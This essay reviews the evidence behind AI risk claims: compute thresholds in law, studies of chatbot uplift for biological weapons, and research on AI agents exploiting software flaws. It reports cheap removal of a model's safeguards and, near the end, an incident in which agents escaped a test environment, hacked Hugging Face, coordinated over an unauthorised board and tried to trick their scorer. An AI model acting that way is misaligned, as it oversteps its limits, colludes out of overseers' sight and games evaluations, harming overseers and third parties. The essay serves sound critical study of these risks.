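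Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in another 2024 preprint, *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk. But a developer can estimate it before training, measuring it is cheap, and a high threshold exempts small companies, which can't afford that much compute. They therefore recommended using compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Tests of the model itself would then determine which safeguards it needs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches much the same view after summarising both sides.

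The two positions are closer than they look. If crossing the threshold only obliges a developer to test and report, the developer of a harmless model above it just has some paperwork to do. Hooker's objection still applies to dangerous models below the threshold, because they wouldn't be selected for testing. How serious this is depends on how often such models appear, but the scaling-law papers measured loss, not the frequency of dangerous models.

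The papers don't support any particular threshold either. For a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, Besiroglu's corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.91 at 10^25 FLOP and 1.88 at 10^26. Both are long extrapolations from much smaller models, but the curve between them is smooth, with no step that might mark where danger begins. Choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 is a judgement about how many developers to regulate.

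### What has changed by 2026

Training has become more efficient, so a fixed threshold now corresponds to a more capable model than it did in 2023. According to the Reason Foundation's article, efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would need about 1.9 × 10^25 by December 2026, still above the EU threshold but far below California's. Research on language models specifically has found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which would reduce the figure to about 4 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

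Developers have also been increasing training compute, which has doubled about every six months for leading models, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, it would grow from the EU threshold to the Californian one in under two years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and only two exceeded 10^26. It extrapolates earlier trends to forecast about 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with wide margins of error.

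Fixed computing thresholds are becoming worse at identifying the most capable models. A growing number of models exceed them, including many that will no longer be near the frontier, while efficient developers can build increasingly capable models without reaching them.

Inference, the computation a model performs when it is used, can make the model more capable without adding to its training total. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often do better on hard problems when they can write more. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that every one counts training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. It still considers thresholds useful for identifying models at the training stage. SB 53 partly addresses the shift to reasoning models because its total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further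 training developers use to teach models to reason.

The EU can adapt its rule most easily. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not need the full approval of Parliament (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). It can also consider other criteria, including test results, the size of the training dataset and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert it to risky models that the threshold misses. The choice of which models to cover has mattered more since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained enforcement powers over these models. It can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining frontier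 model* that the EU threshold was still 10^25 in October and that New York has joined California at 10^26.

California's rule is harder to change. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust the definitions, but legislators removed that power, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Instead, the California Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and only the Legislature can adopt them. The law, reproduced in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, requires the department to favour definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but is harder to verify than its defenders hoped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators still depend on figures that developers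 report and have no independent technical way to check them.

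## Chatbots and biological weapons: from uncontrolled exercises to a randomised trial

Compute thresholds are a crude substitute for measuring danger directly. Researchers have tried to measure one danger, that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. In 2023, two preprints warned of this danger but did not measure uplift. The first large trial in a real laboratory came out in February 2026, and the AI models helped less than most experts had predicted.

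### Two exercises without a control group

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour class at MIT. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Each group then reported what it had learned, and those reports are the study's data. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified pandemic-capable viruses, chatbots would make them "widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training.

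The paper acknowledges that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process, and its methods section, at the very end, calls the work a "qualitative classroom exercise". The Decoder's article was headlined *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, although nobody in the class created one. The headline omits both cautions, but the article itself mentions that the study was a classroom exercise. It also credits the study to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", apparently confusing Cambridge, Massachusetts, where MIT is, with the English university.

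Some of the same researchers ran a larger exercise that October. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, gave 17 people Meta's own version of Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone could download, and a version trained further to remove its safeguards. Participants pretended to be bioterrorists, told both models so, and tried to learn how to obtain a dangerous virus. Meta's version nearly always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to answer them. Nobody obtained all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one participant came close, according to a checklist that the team kept private.

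This is decent evidence that safeguards on a published model are easy to remove. The alteration cost about $200, while training the original model cost several million. But the comparison was between a model that refused and one that answered, so it doesn't show how either compares with a search engine.

Measuring uplift requires a control group of people who attempt the same task without AI, and neither team had one. If 8 out of 10 people with a chatbot find some piece of information, the chatbot has quadrupled the success rate if only 2 out of 10 people find it with the internet alone, but has added nothing if 8 out of 10 do. Participants in both exercises could also search the web while they used the chatbots, so their successes were not clearly due to the AI.

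Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that they were claiming only that chatbots make information quicker and easier to understand, not that chatbots provide information people can't get elsewhere. That is plausible, but it is still a claim about uplift, which a control group could have tested.

### How the claim reached policymakers

In September 2023, between the two preprints, the Centre for the Governance of AI published an influential policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in it that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, and biological weapons were among their main examples. They published about a month before Gopal's team, so of the two preprints they could cite only the classroom exercise. They cited it as evidence that AI could materially assist weapons development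 and reduce the expertise needed for hazardous research. They also cited Sandbrink's preprint *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), in which he reports no experiment and describes it as an open question whether chatbots teach such topics better than search engines do. Gopal's team then cited the policy paper in their recommendations to support the point that nobody can stop outsiders from removing a published model's safeguards.

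Other authors were less careful. *Large Language Models and Biorisk* (2023), a commentary in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, stated that AI assistants "have been shown to significantly reduce barriers" for people who want to make dangerous pathogens. The first substantial comparisons between chatbots and the internet alone did not come out until January 2024.

The influence on government is harder to trace. In his October 2023 executive order, the one with the 10^26 threshold, President Biden expressed concern about models that could lower the "barrier of entry for non-experts" to biological and other weapons, as the Center for Health Security (2024) noted in a comment to a federal agency. The order cites no research for this. Gopal's preprint was only days old when Biden signed the order, so it is very unlikely to have shaped the wording. The classroom exercise could have, but the same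 worry had other sources. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that AI systems could already fill in some of the difficult steps, though "incompletely and unreliably", and might fill in all of them within two to three years. He based this on Anthropic's own testing, but the company had not published the data.

A clearer case is the US government's 2024 report on models with published weights, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Its section *Public Safety* cites Sandbrink's preprint and the policy paper by Seger and colleagues, but neither of the two exercises. It relies most on a controlled study by the research organisation RAND.

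NTIA then overstated the evidence in the other direction, writing that no current model offered any uplift over information on the internet. The footnote to that sentence cites no supporting study, only a possible counterexample, the protein-structure program AlphaFold. Earlier in the same text, NTIA had more fairly called the comparison between open models and search engines unclear.

### The "Propaganda or Science" dispute

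In November 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, published *Propaganda or Science*, an essay that traced every citation about biological risk in the policy paper to its source. 1a3orn proposed two minimum tests for such evidence. The first is whether the AI can provide something that people can't easily get from textbooks, videos or a search engine. The second is whether missing information is what stops people. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is getting enriched uranium, so a chatbot that explained the physics would make little difference. If 99.9% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in something other than knowledge, AI can remove at most the remaining 0.1%.

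1a3orn found almost nothing that met these standards. Anthropic's statements presented conclusions without data. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model working with compounds that were already public. Sandbrink's paper was openly speculative. The MIT class was the only experiment specifically about chatbots and biological weapons. The long list of citations gave what 1a3orn called "an illusion of evidence", because so much of it led back to this one exercise, which could not answer the question.

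1a3orn's criticism of the citations was largely correct, but two other parts of the essay are weaker. One is its description of the policy paper as arguing for a ban on powerful open models. Commenters pointed out a footnote in which Seger and colleagues say they do not claim that existing models are already too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the distinction between current and future models deserved more attention, but replied that the paper wasn't consistent about it. In the same footnote, Seger and colleagues decline to predict how risky the next generation will be, while in the main text they call it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could pose extreme risks. The reply has some force, because a recommendation to act before the next generation arrives needs some evidence about the current one.

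The essay also suggests that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, may have got the results it wanted, since it had funded many of the organisations involved. Commenters replied that it had also funded the institute of a researcher whose paper 1a3orn cites for the opposite view. Researchers who share a worry tend to cite one another regardless of funding, and the funding pattern is not enough to establish whether anyone meant to influence the results.

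In a long reply, a co-author of the October preprint agreed that an internet-only group would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered one beforehand but decided against it. The co-author also accepted that the paper does not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but said its main point was about future models, which would act as cheap expert tutors. The co-author suggested that anyone who doubted this should consider whether they would also bet that AI would have roughly no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years.

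That forecast is reasonable, and progress since then has made it more plausible. But the exercise adds very little support for it, since one could make the same argument without recruiting anyone. In *Public Weights?* (2023), a colleague of several of the researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio liked much of the preprint but thought its intended point was unclear.

The preprint also changed while people were arguing about it. Gopal's team had further trained the altered model on virology papers, and critics objected that any dangerous information might have come from those papers. In a second version, posted on November 1, the team stated that this extra training made no appreciable difference. 1a3orn noted that they did not report a test comparing the model before and after the training.

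### Controlled tests of planning and knowledge

Two organisations soon published the missing comparison between people with and without a language model. In January 2024 RAND published a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in which 36 people, including experts and novices, planned a hypothetical biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Judges found no significant difference between the plans. People with one of the models scored slightly lower than those without AI, and people with the other scored slightly higher. The sample was small. Participants also used public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so a criminal with an unrestricted model might have done better.

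OpenAI ran a similar test with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and let participants use a research version of GPT-4 that was less likely to refuse. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. If the difference between the groups is real, it suggests that people who already know some biology benefit more than novices.

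Both studies tested planning on paper, using models that companies soon replaced. By early 2025, newer models scored much higher on biology tests. The most influential of these tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced in an April 2025 preprint. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and some require interpreting an image. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI and Google have since reported results on the test in their own safety documents.

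Such a test shows that a model can answer questions experts find hard, but a novice may not know which question to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. The test also doesn't measure manual skill, and an expert who scores badly on it can still work in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, noting that specialists write the questions in technical language for other specialists, yet people often read the scores as a measure of what AI could do for amateurs.

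Companies had to decide what to do before anyone had tested this. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that its models helped novices somewhat with planning, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. It still added stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous biology questions and block the answers. Anthropic said it had not established that the model needed these protections but could no longer rule it out. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

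By then, a few researchers were moving from written exercises to laboratory work. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran a pilot in which ten novices, some with AI and some without, tried to get harmless bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. The AI users seemed to do somewhat better, but with so few people the difference could easily have been due to chance.

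### The Active Site trial

Hong's preprint reports a trial fifteen times as large. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, about half of whom studied biological subjects. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

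From June 26 to August 22, 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and an objective for each task, but nobody showed them how to reach it. All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group, so that both groups would start with similar skills. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. Active Site blocked AI tools for the other group, including the AI summaries in search results.

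Three of the five tasks made up the "core" sequence, a simplified version of the work involved in building a virus from its genetic code, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The main outcome, which the team registered before the trial, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The team lowered the standard for one task after the trial ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI.

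| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. These percentages count the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, so a group can't look better because its weakest members dropped out.

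The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, which successful participants with AI finished sooner and in fewer attempts. The difference in success on that task fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance among everyone who started the trial (P = 0.059), but was significant among those who attended nearly all the sessions (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues compared several tasks in two sets of participants, so at least one result was fairly likely to look significant by chance.

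The AI models were least useful with DNA. They often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and novices had trouble recognising the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a written description of it. During the trial, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

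### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Hong and colleagues report P = 0.759 for the main result. Nine people completed the core sequence. If AI made no difference, each of them was about equally likely to be in either group, and four or more would be in the AI group about three quarters of the time, which is what 0.759 means. The result is what one would expect if AI had no effect, but it could also easily occur if AI helped moderately.

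The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its completion rate would have been higher than the other group's.

The trial was so imprecise because the tasks were much harder than the team expected. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

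In a post-hoc analysis, meaning one chosen after seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model estimates that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) It also gives about an 85% chance that the true effect is positive. This is weaker evidence than a result from an analysis chosen in advance, because researchers who can choose among many models after seeing the results may favour one that shows an effect.

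The team also divided the tasks into smaller steps, and for 21 of the 22, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has completed the first four, so a few capable people can put their group ahead on many steps at once. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the count as 16 out of 17. Either count suggests that AI helped people start the tasks and get further through them, even if it rarely helped them finish.

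The trial does make a very large effect unlikely. Models from mid-2025 probably did not make novices four or five times as likely to complete a typical laboratory task. That conclusion doesn't extend to newer models, or to someone who spends a year on the work instead of eight weeks. The trial also didn't test the whole process of making a weapon, since Active Site supplied the equipment and materials. The results come from an unreviewed preprint, and one of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry group whose members include the companies that made the models. But the funders had no authority over the design, and random assignment, blinded judging and a main outcome fixed in advance left them little opportunity to influence the result.

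### A large effect on a screen

The same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that AI helped novices a great deal. They tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that could be solved at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results.

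The interval in this study begins almost exactly where the interval for the typical laboratory task ends. The two results don't contradict each other, because one measures accuracy on questions and the other measures success at physical tasks. On a written question, a novice can copy the model's answer without understanding it. The models did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse. But in a laboratory, a novice has to find the right materials, carry out each step by hand and notice when something has gone wrong.

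The computer-based study is better evidence about planning and learning, and the Active Site trial is better evidence about hands-on work. Someone trying to make a weapon would need to do all of these, so a policymaker who saw only one of the papers could be misled. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report could not include either paper because both came out after its deadline for evidence.

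### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions for the core sequence.

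| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. The virologists look better on uplift itself, because their two medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, close to the post-hoc estimate for a typical task, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. But the groups are small, and none of the differences between them that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

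The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change seems sensible after an imprecise trial of models that would be obsolete long before 2028. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate rose to 0.7%. But they predicted that only about 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

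### Lessons from the trial and later results

METR's Luca Righetti helped run the trial, and METR has published five lessons from it. The most basic is that careful trials take too long to fit the industry's release schedule. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the novices were in the laboratory. METR therefore proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quick tests companies run on each model are still informative.

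Staffing was a bigger obstacle to the trial than money. Four people worked on it full-time for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which is less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions, but more than METR's estimate of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Trials of whether AI helps experts design new weapons would be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for that kind of research.

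METR also warns against treating such a trial as conclusive. The participants may have used AI badly (40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong), and people will probably get better at using these tools. However, participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so a lack of practice alone may not explain the disappointing results.

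The last lesson is that a company that waits for a trial to reveal a serious risk will not have safeguards ready, because classifiers take months to build. On this view, the precautions of 2025 were defensible even though the later trial found no significant uplift in the core sequence. The trial could not exclude a moderate effect, and the companies were about to release stronger models. Classifiers also block legitimate questions from scientists, but METR argues that using them early gives companies time to reduce such errors.

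Its proposal for regular trials works less well for models whose weights anyone can download. If a trial reveals a danger in a model that a company runs on its own computers, the company can tighten the safeguards afterwards, but it can't do that with a model people have already downloaded. Gopal and colleagues were right to stress this difference in 2023, although their exercise could not show how much danger it creates.

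Later results suggest that trained biologists gain more from AI than novices do, at least in planning. In a late-2025 test by Anthropic, people with doctorates scored almost twice as well on a virology planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company reported a test in which 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 64% of the available points, against 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The judges did not consider even the best plan fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own products, and both tests measured only plans on paper. As of mid-2026, nobody appeared to have published a controlled trial of what experienced biologists can do with AI in a laboratory.

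## The 2024 claim that AI agents can exploit known software flaws

The biology studies measured how much a chatbot helps a person, but in computer security researchers can also test whether an AI system can carry out an attack alone. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of real software flaws. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is public but that some users have not yet fixed. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maker does not yet know about.

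### What the preprint tested

The team, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, collected 15 flaws. Fourteen came from CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and one came from a 2017 research paper. The team included only flaws in open-source software that it could recreate on an isolated test system. It then used GPT-4 and 91 lines of code to build an agent, a program that lets a language model use tools and react to the results. The agent had a web browser, a command line and a search engine. It received the public description of each flaw and had five tries at each, and the researchers checked by hand whether it had succeeded.

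| Test | Flaws exploited | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the description | 13 of 15 | 87% | 60% to 98% |
| Only flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended | 9 of 11 | 82% | 48% to 98% |
| GPT-4 without the description | 1 of 15 | 7% | 0.2% to 32% |
| Each of nine other models, with the description | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 22% |

Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because they are valid only if the 15 flaws are a random sample of public ones. The team could include only flaws it managed to reproduce, and those may be easier to exploit than most.

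A flaw also counts toward the 87% if any of the five tries worked. A single try succeeded 40% of the time. Attackers can often try again, so counting this way is reasonable, but someone who sees only "87%" could easily mistake it for the success rate of a single try.

The comparison with other models was narrow. The nine that failed were GPT-3.5 and eight open models, and none came from Anthropic or Google. Two standard security scanners also exploited none of the flaws, but the team couldn't run the scanners on several of them.

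### How the finding spread

The preprint is dated April 11, 2024. The Register's story came out six days later, according to the listing in Vumetric's *OpenAI's GPT-4 can exploit real vulnerabilities by reading security advisories* (2024). The next day, Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) extended the result from 13 selected flaws to "most public vulnerabilities affecting real-world systems". The headline of TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* got the main distinction wrong by calling known flaws zero-day, although the article explained that GPT-4 needed the public description.

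Slashdot's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Real Vulnerabilities By Reading Security Advisories* (2024) repeated the preprint's estimate that a successful attack cost $8.80. Fang and colleagues calculated this by dividing the average cost of a run, $3.52, by the 40% success rate. They compared it with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, but did not time any experts.

In June the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, republished a security company's article under the title *AI is Now Exploiting Known Vulnerabilities* (2024). The title suggests that attacks were under way, although the experiment used only isolated test systems. The article mentioned that some people thought the sample was small. The Illinois team soon treated the result as settled, and opened the abstract of its next preprint by stating that researchers "have shown" that agents can exploit real flaws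 from a description. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced that abstract in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*.

Some coverage was sceptical. In an interview for IBM, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology doubted the 87% figure (Gregory, 2024). He saw language models as a "co-pilot for hacking" that still needed human instructions.

It is harder to show that governments relied on the April preprint. The *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, came out in May 2024, about five weeks after the preprint. Its section on cyberattacks cites the Illinois team's February preprint about hacking websites, not the April one. It cites the February preprint as one of several sources showing that AI could do narrow tasks "such as hacking a highly insecure website", but also as evidence that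 models could not yet carry out long, multi-step attacks. The report found "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated work in a way that would favour attackers.

The next edition, in January 2025, went further and stated that models could find and exploit some flaws on their own. TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* followed that statement with a link to a story about the 87% result. TechRepublic added the link, but a reader might take it to mean that the official report relied on the preprint.

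Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was more sceptical in a 2024 assessment. As Silicon Saxony reported, it concluded that AI agents that could break into computer systems completely on their own did not exist and were highly unlikely to exist in the near future.

### Rohlf's objection

Ten days after the date on the preprint, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a detailed reply, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He reported finding working exploits online for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to them. Because the agent could search the web, it might have found someone else's exploit and run it.

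The team's one precaution against copying was to include eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. But an agent with a search engine could still look up exploits to copy.

Copying can't explain every success. GPT-4 succeeded on 13 of the 15 flaws. If 11 of the 15 had public exploits, GPT-4 could have copied 9 to 11 of its successes, but the other 2 to 4 could not have come from the exploits Rohlf found. One of those 2 to 4 successes was the attack from the 2017 paper, which anyone could read.

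The sharp drop without the description also fits Rohlf's explanation. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, but without a description GPT-4 correctly identified five of the 15 flaws and exploited only one of them. If finding the flaw had been the main obstacle, it should have exploited about four of the five. The description may have mattered partly because it told the agent what to search for. Another possibility, suggested by Fang and colleagues, is that the agent planned poorly and ran out of working memory.

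The section on identifying flaws also contains an error. It reports that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the 11 newer flaws, which would be about six, but GPT-4 identified only five of all 15.

Rohlf proposed giving GPT-4 a flaw's description but no internet access. He tried this on one flaw, and GPT-4 failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. This is weak evidence because he tested only one flaw and does not report giving the model the tools or repeated attempts that Fang's agent had.

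The logs of the original runs could have settled the matter, but the team did not publish the logs, code or prompts. In its ethics statement, the team wrote that OpenAI, which had seen the findings before publication, had explicitly asked it not to release the prompts. The team offered them on request and noted that other papers withhold details for ethical reasons. Rohlf replied that attackers probably had similar tools already, so secrecy mainly hurt defenders. OpenAI's request doesn't explain why the team omitted a list of the web pages the agent had opened, or at least a count of the runs in which the agent had found a public exploit.

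Rohlf also went beyond his evidence when he wrote, without offering a measurement, that AI helped defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers. Even if the agent copied every exploit, the result had some practical importance, because real attackers also use public exploits. An agent that can find, adapt and run one without help still makes slow patching more dangerous.

### A larger test from the same laboratory

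A year later, several of the same researchers built a larger public test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025). They collected 40 critical flaws in web applications and used them to test three kinds of agent, all using GPT-4o. They said their laboratory's earlier test sets covered too few flaws and types of attack. They also thanked the US AI Safety Institute for its contributions, which is a clearer link to government than any citation of the original preprint.

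The agents did much worse than 87%, but the paper is inconsistent about how much worse. Its abstract and introduction give a best result of 13% (with the public description and five attempts, according to the introduction), while its results section gives 25% with the description. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the original result as 12.5%, or five of 40 flaws, and notes that a later audit found problems with how the test judged success.

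Even 25% is far below the bottom of the original interval, so chance in the selection of the 15 flaws is unlikely to explain the difference. The new flaws may have been harder. Zhu and colleagues also stopped their agents after 30 steps, whereas GPT-4 had averaged more than 30 actions on five of the original 15 flaws. Because the new test used a different model and different agents, it can't show that the first result was wrong, but it does show that the 87% figure was weak evidence about public flaws in general.

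### What AI could do by 2026

The closest later test of the original claim came from Anthropic in June 2026. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models recent security patches, the repairs that software makers publish, and asked them to build working exploits. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up anyone else's work. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 8 of 18 patches for the Firefox browser and 8 of 21 for Windows. Software checked each Firefox result on the vulnerable and repaired versions of the browser, and each Windows result on a fresh copy of Windows.

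The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Anthropic was testing its own model, and the Firefox tests used only one component of the browser. Still, these tests provide much stronger evidence than the 2024 preprint did. The success rates, 44% and 38%, are lower than the preprint's, even though the model is far more capable than GPT-4. Such rates depend heavily on which flaws the researchers choose.

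The UK government's AI Security Institute had reached a similar conclusion in April. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any before April 2025. The model also took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that this 32-step task would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the test did not establish whether the model could attack a well-protected company. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May a newer version had taken over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and had solved a second simulated network that no model had completed before.

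In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the models had escaped an isolated test environment and used previously unknown flaws and stolen credentials. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model that it never meant to release, and called the incident a "warning shot".

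METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers.

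METR's account is limited because OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential information, and because METR had to rely on AI systems it called "often-unreliable" to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. But the break-in itself is not in doubt. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, disclosed it before OpenAI admitted involvement, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

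The incident goes well beyond what Fang's team tested. In 2024, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw without being given a description of it, and did so on a test system. In 2026, agents found new flaws and used them against a real company that no one had told them to attack. But OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the agents used enormous amounts of computing power, so the break-in doesn't show what an ordinary criminal could do with a released product.

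### Whether the preprint was right in 2024

AI agents can now exploit known software flaws, as the preprint's title states. Whether Fang's evidence supported that title in 2024 depends on what "autonomously exploit" means. The experiment reasonably supports the claim that GPT-4, given internet access and a public description of each flaw, could attack the programs the team chose. It does not show that GPT-4 could work out the attacks itself, because nobody outside the team can tell which ones it copied.

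The 2026 results do little to show whether GPT-4 copied nearly all its attacks from the web or worked them out alone. Mythos Preview, a different model that Anthropic released two years later, would have built its eight Windows exploits in either case. The AI Security Institute's recollection that the best models of 2024 "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks" is more relevant and favours Rohlf, although the institute used different tests.

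By the same reasoning, Rohlf should not be judged by later events. He criticised the evidence for a claim about GPT-4 and limited his reassurance to the models of the time. The BSI, however, made a forecast that is now out of date.

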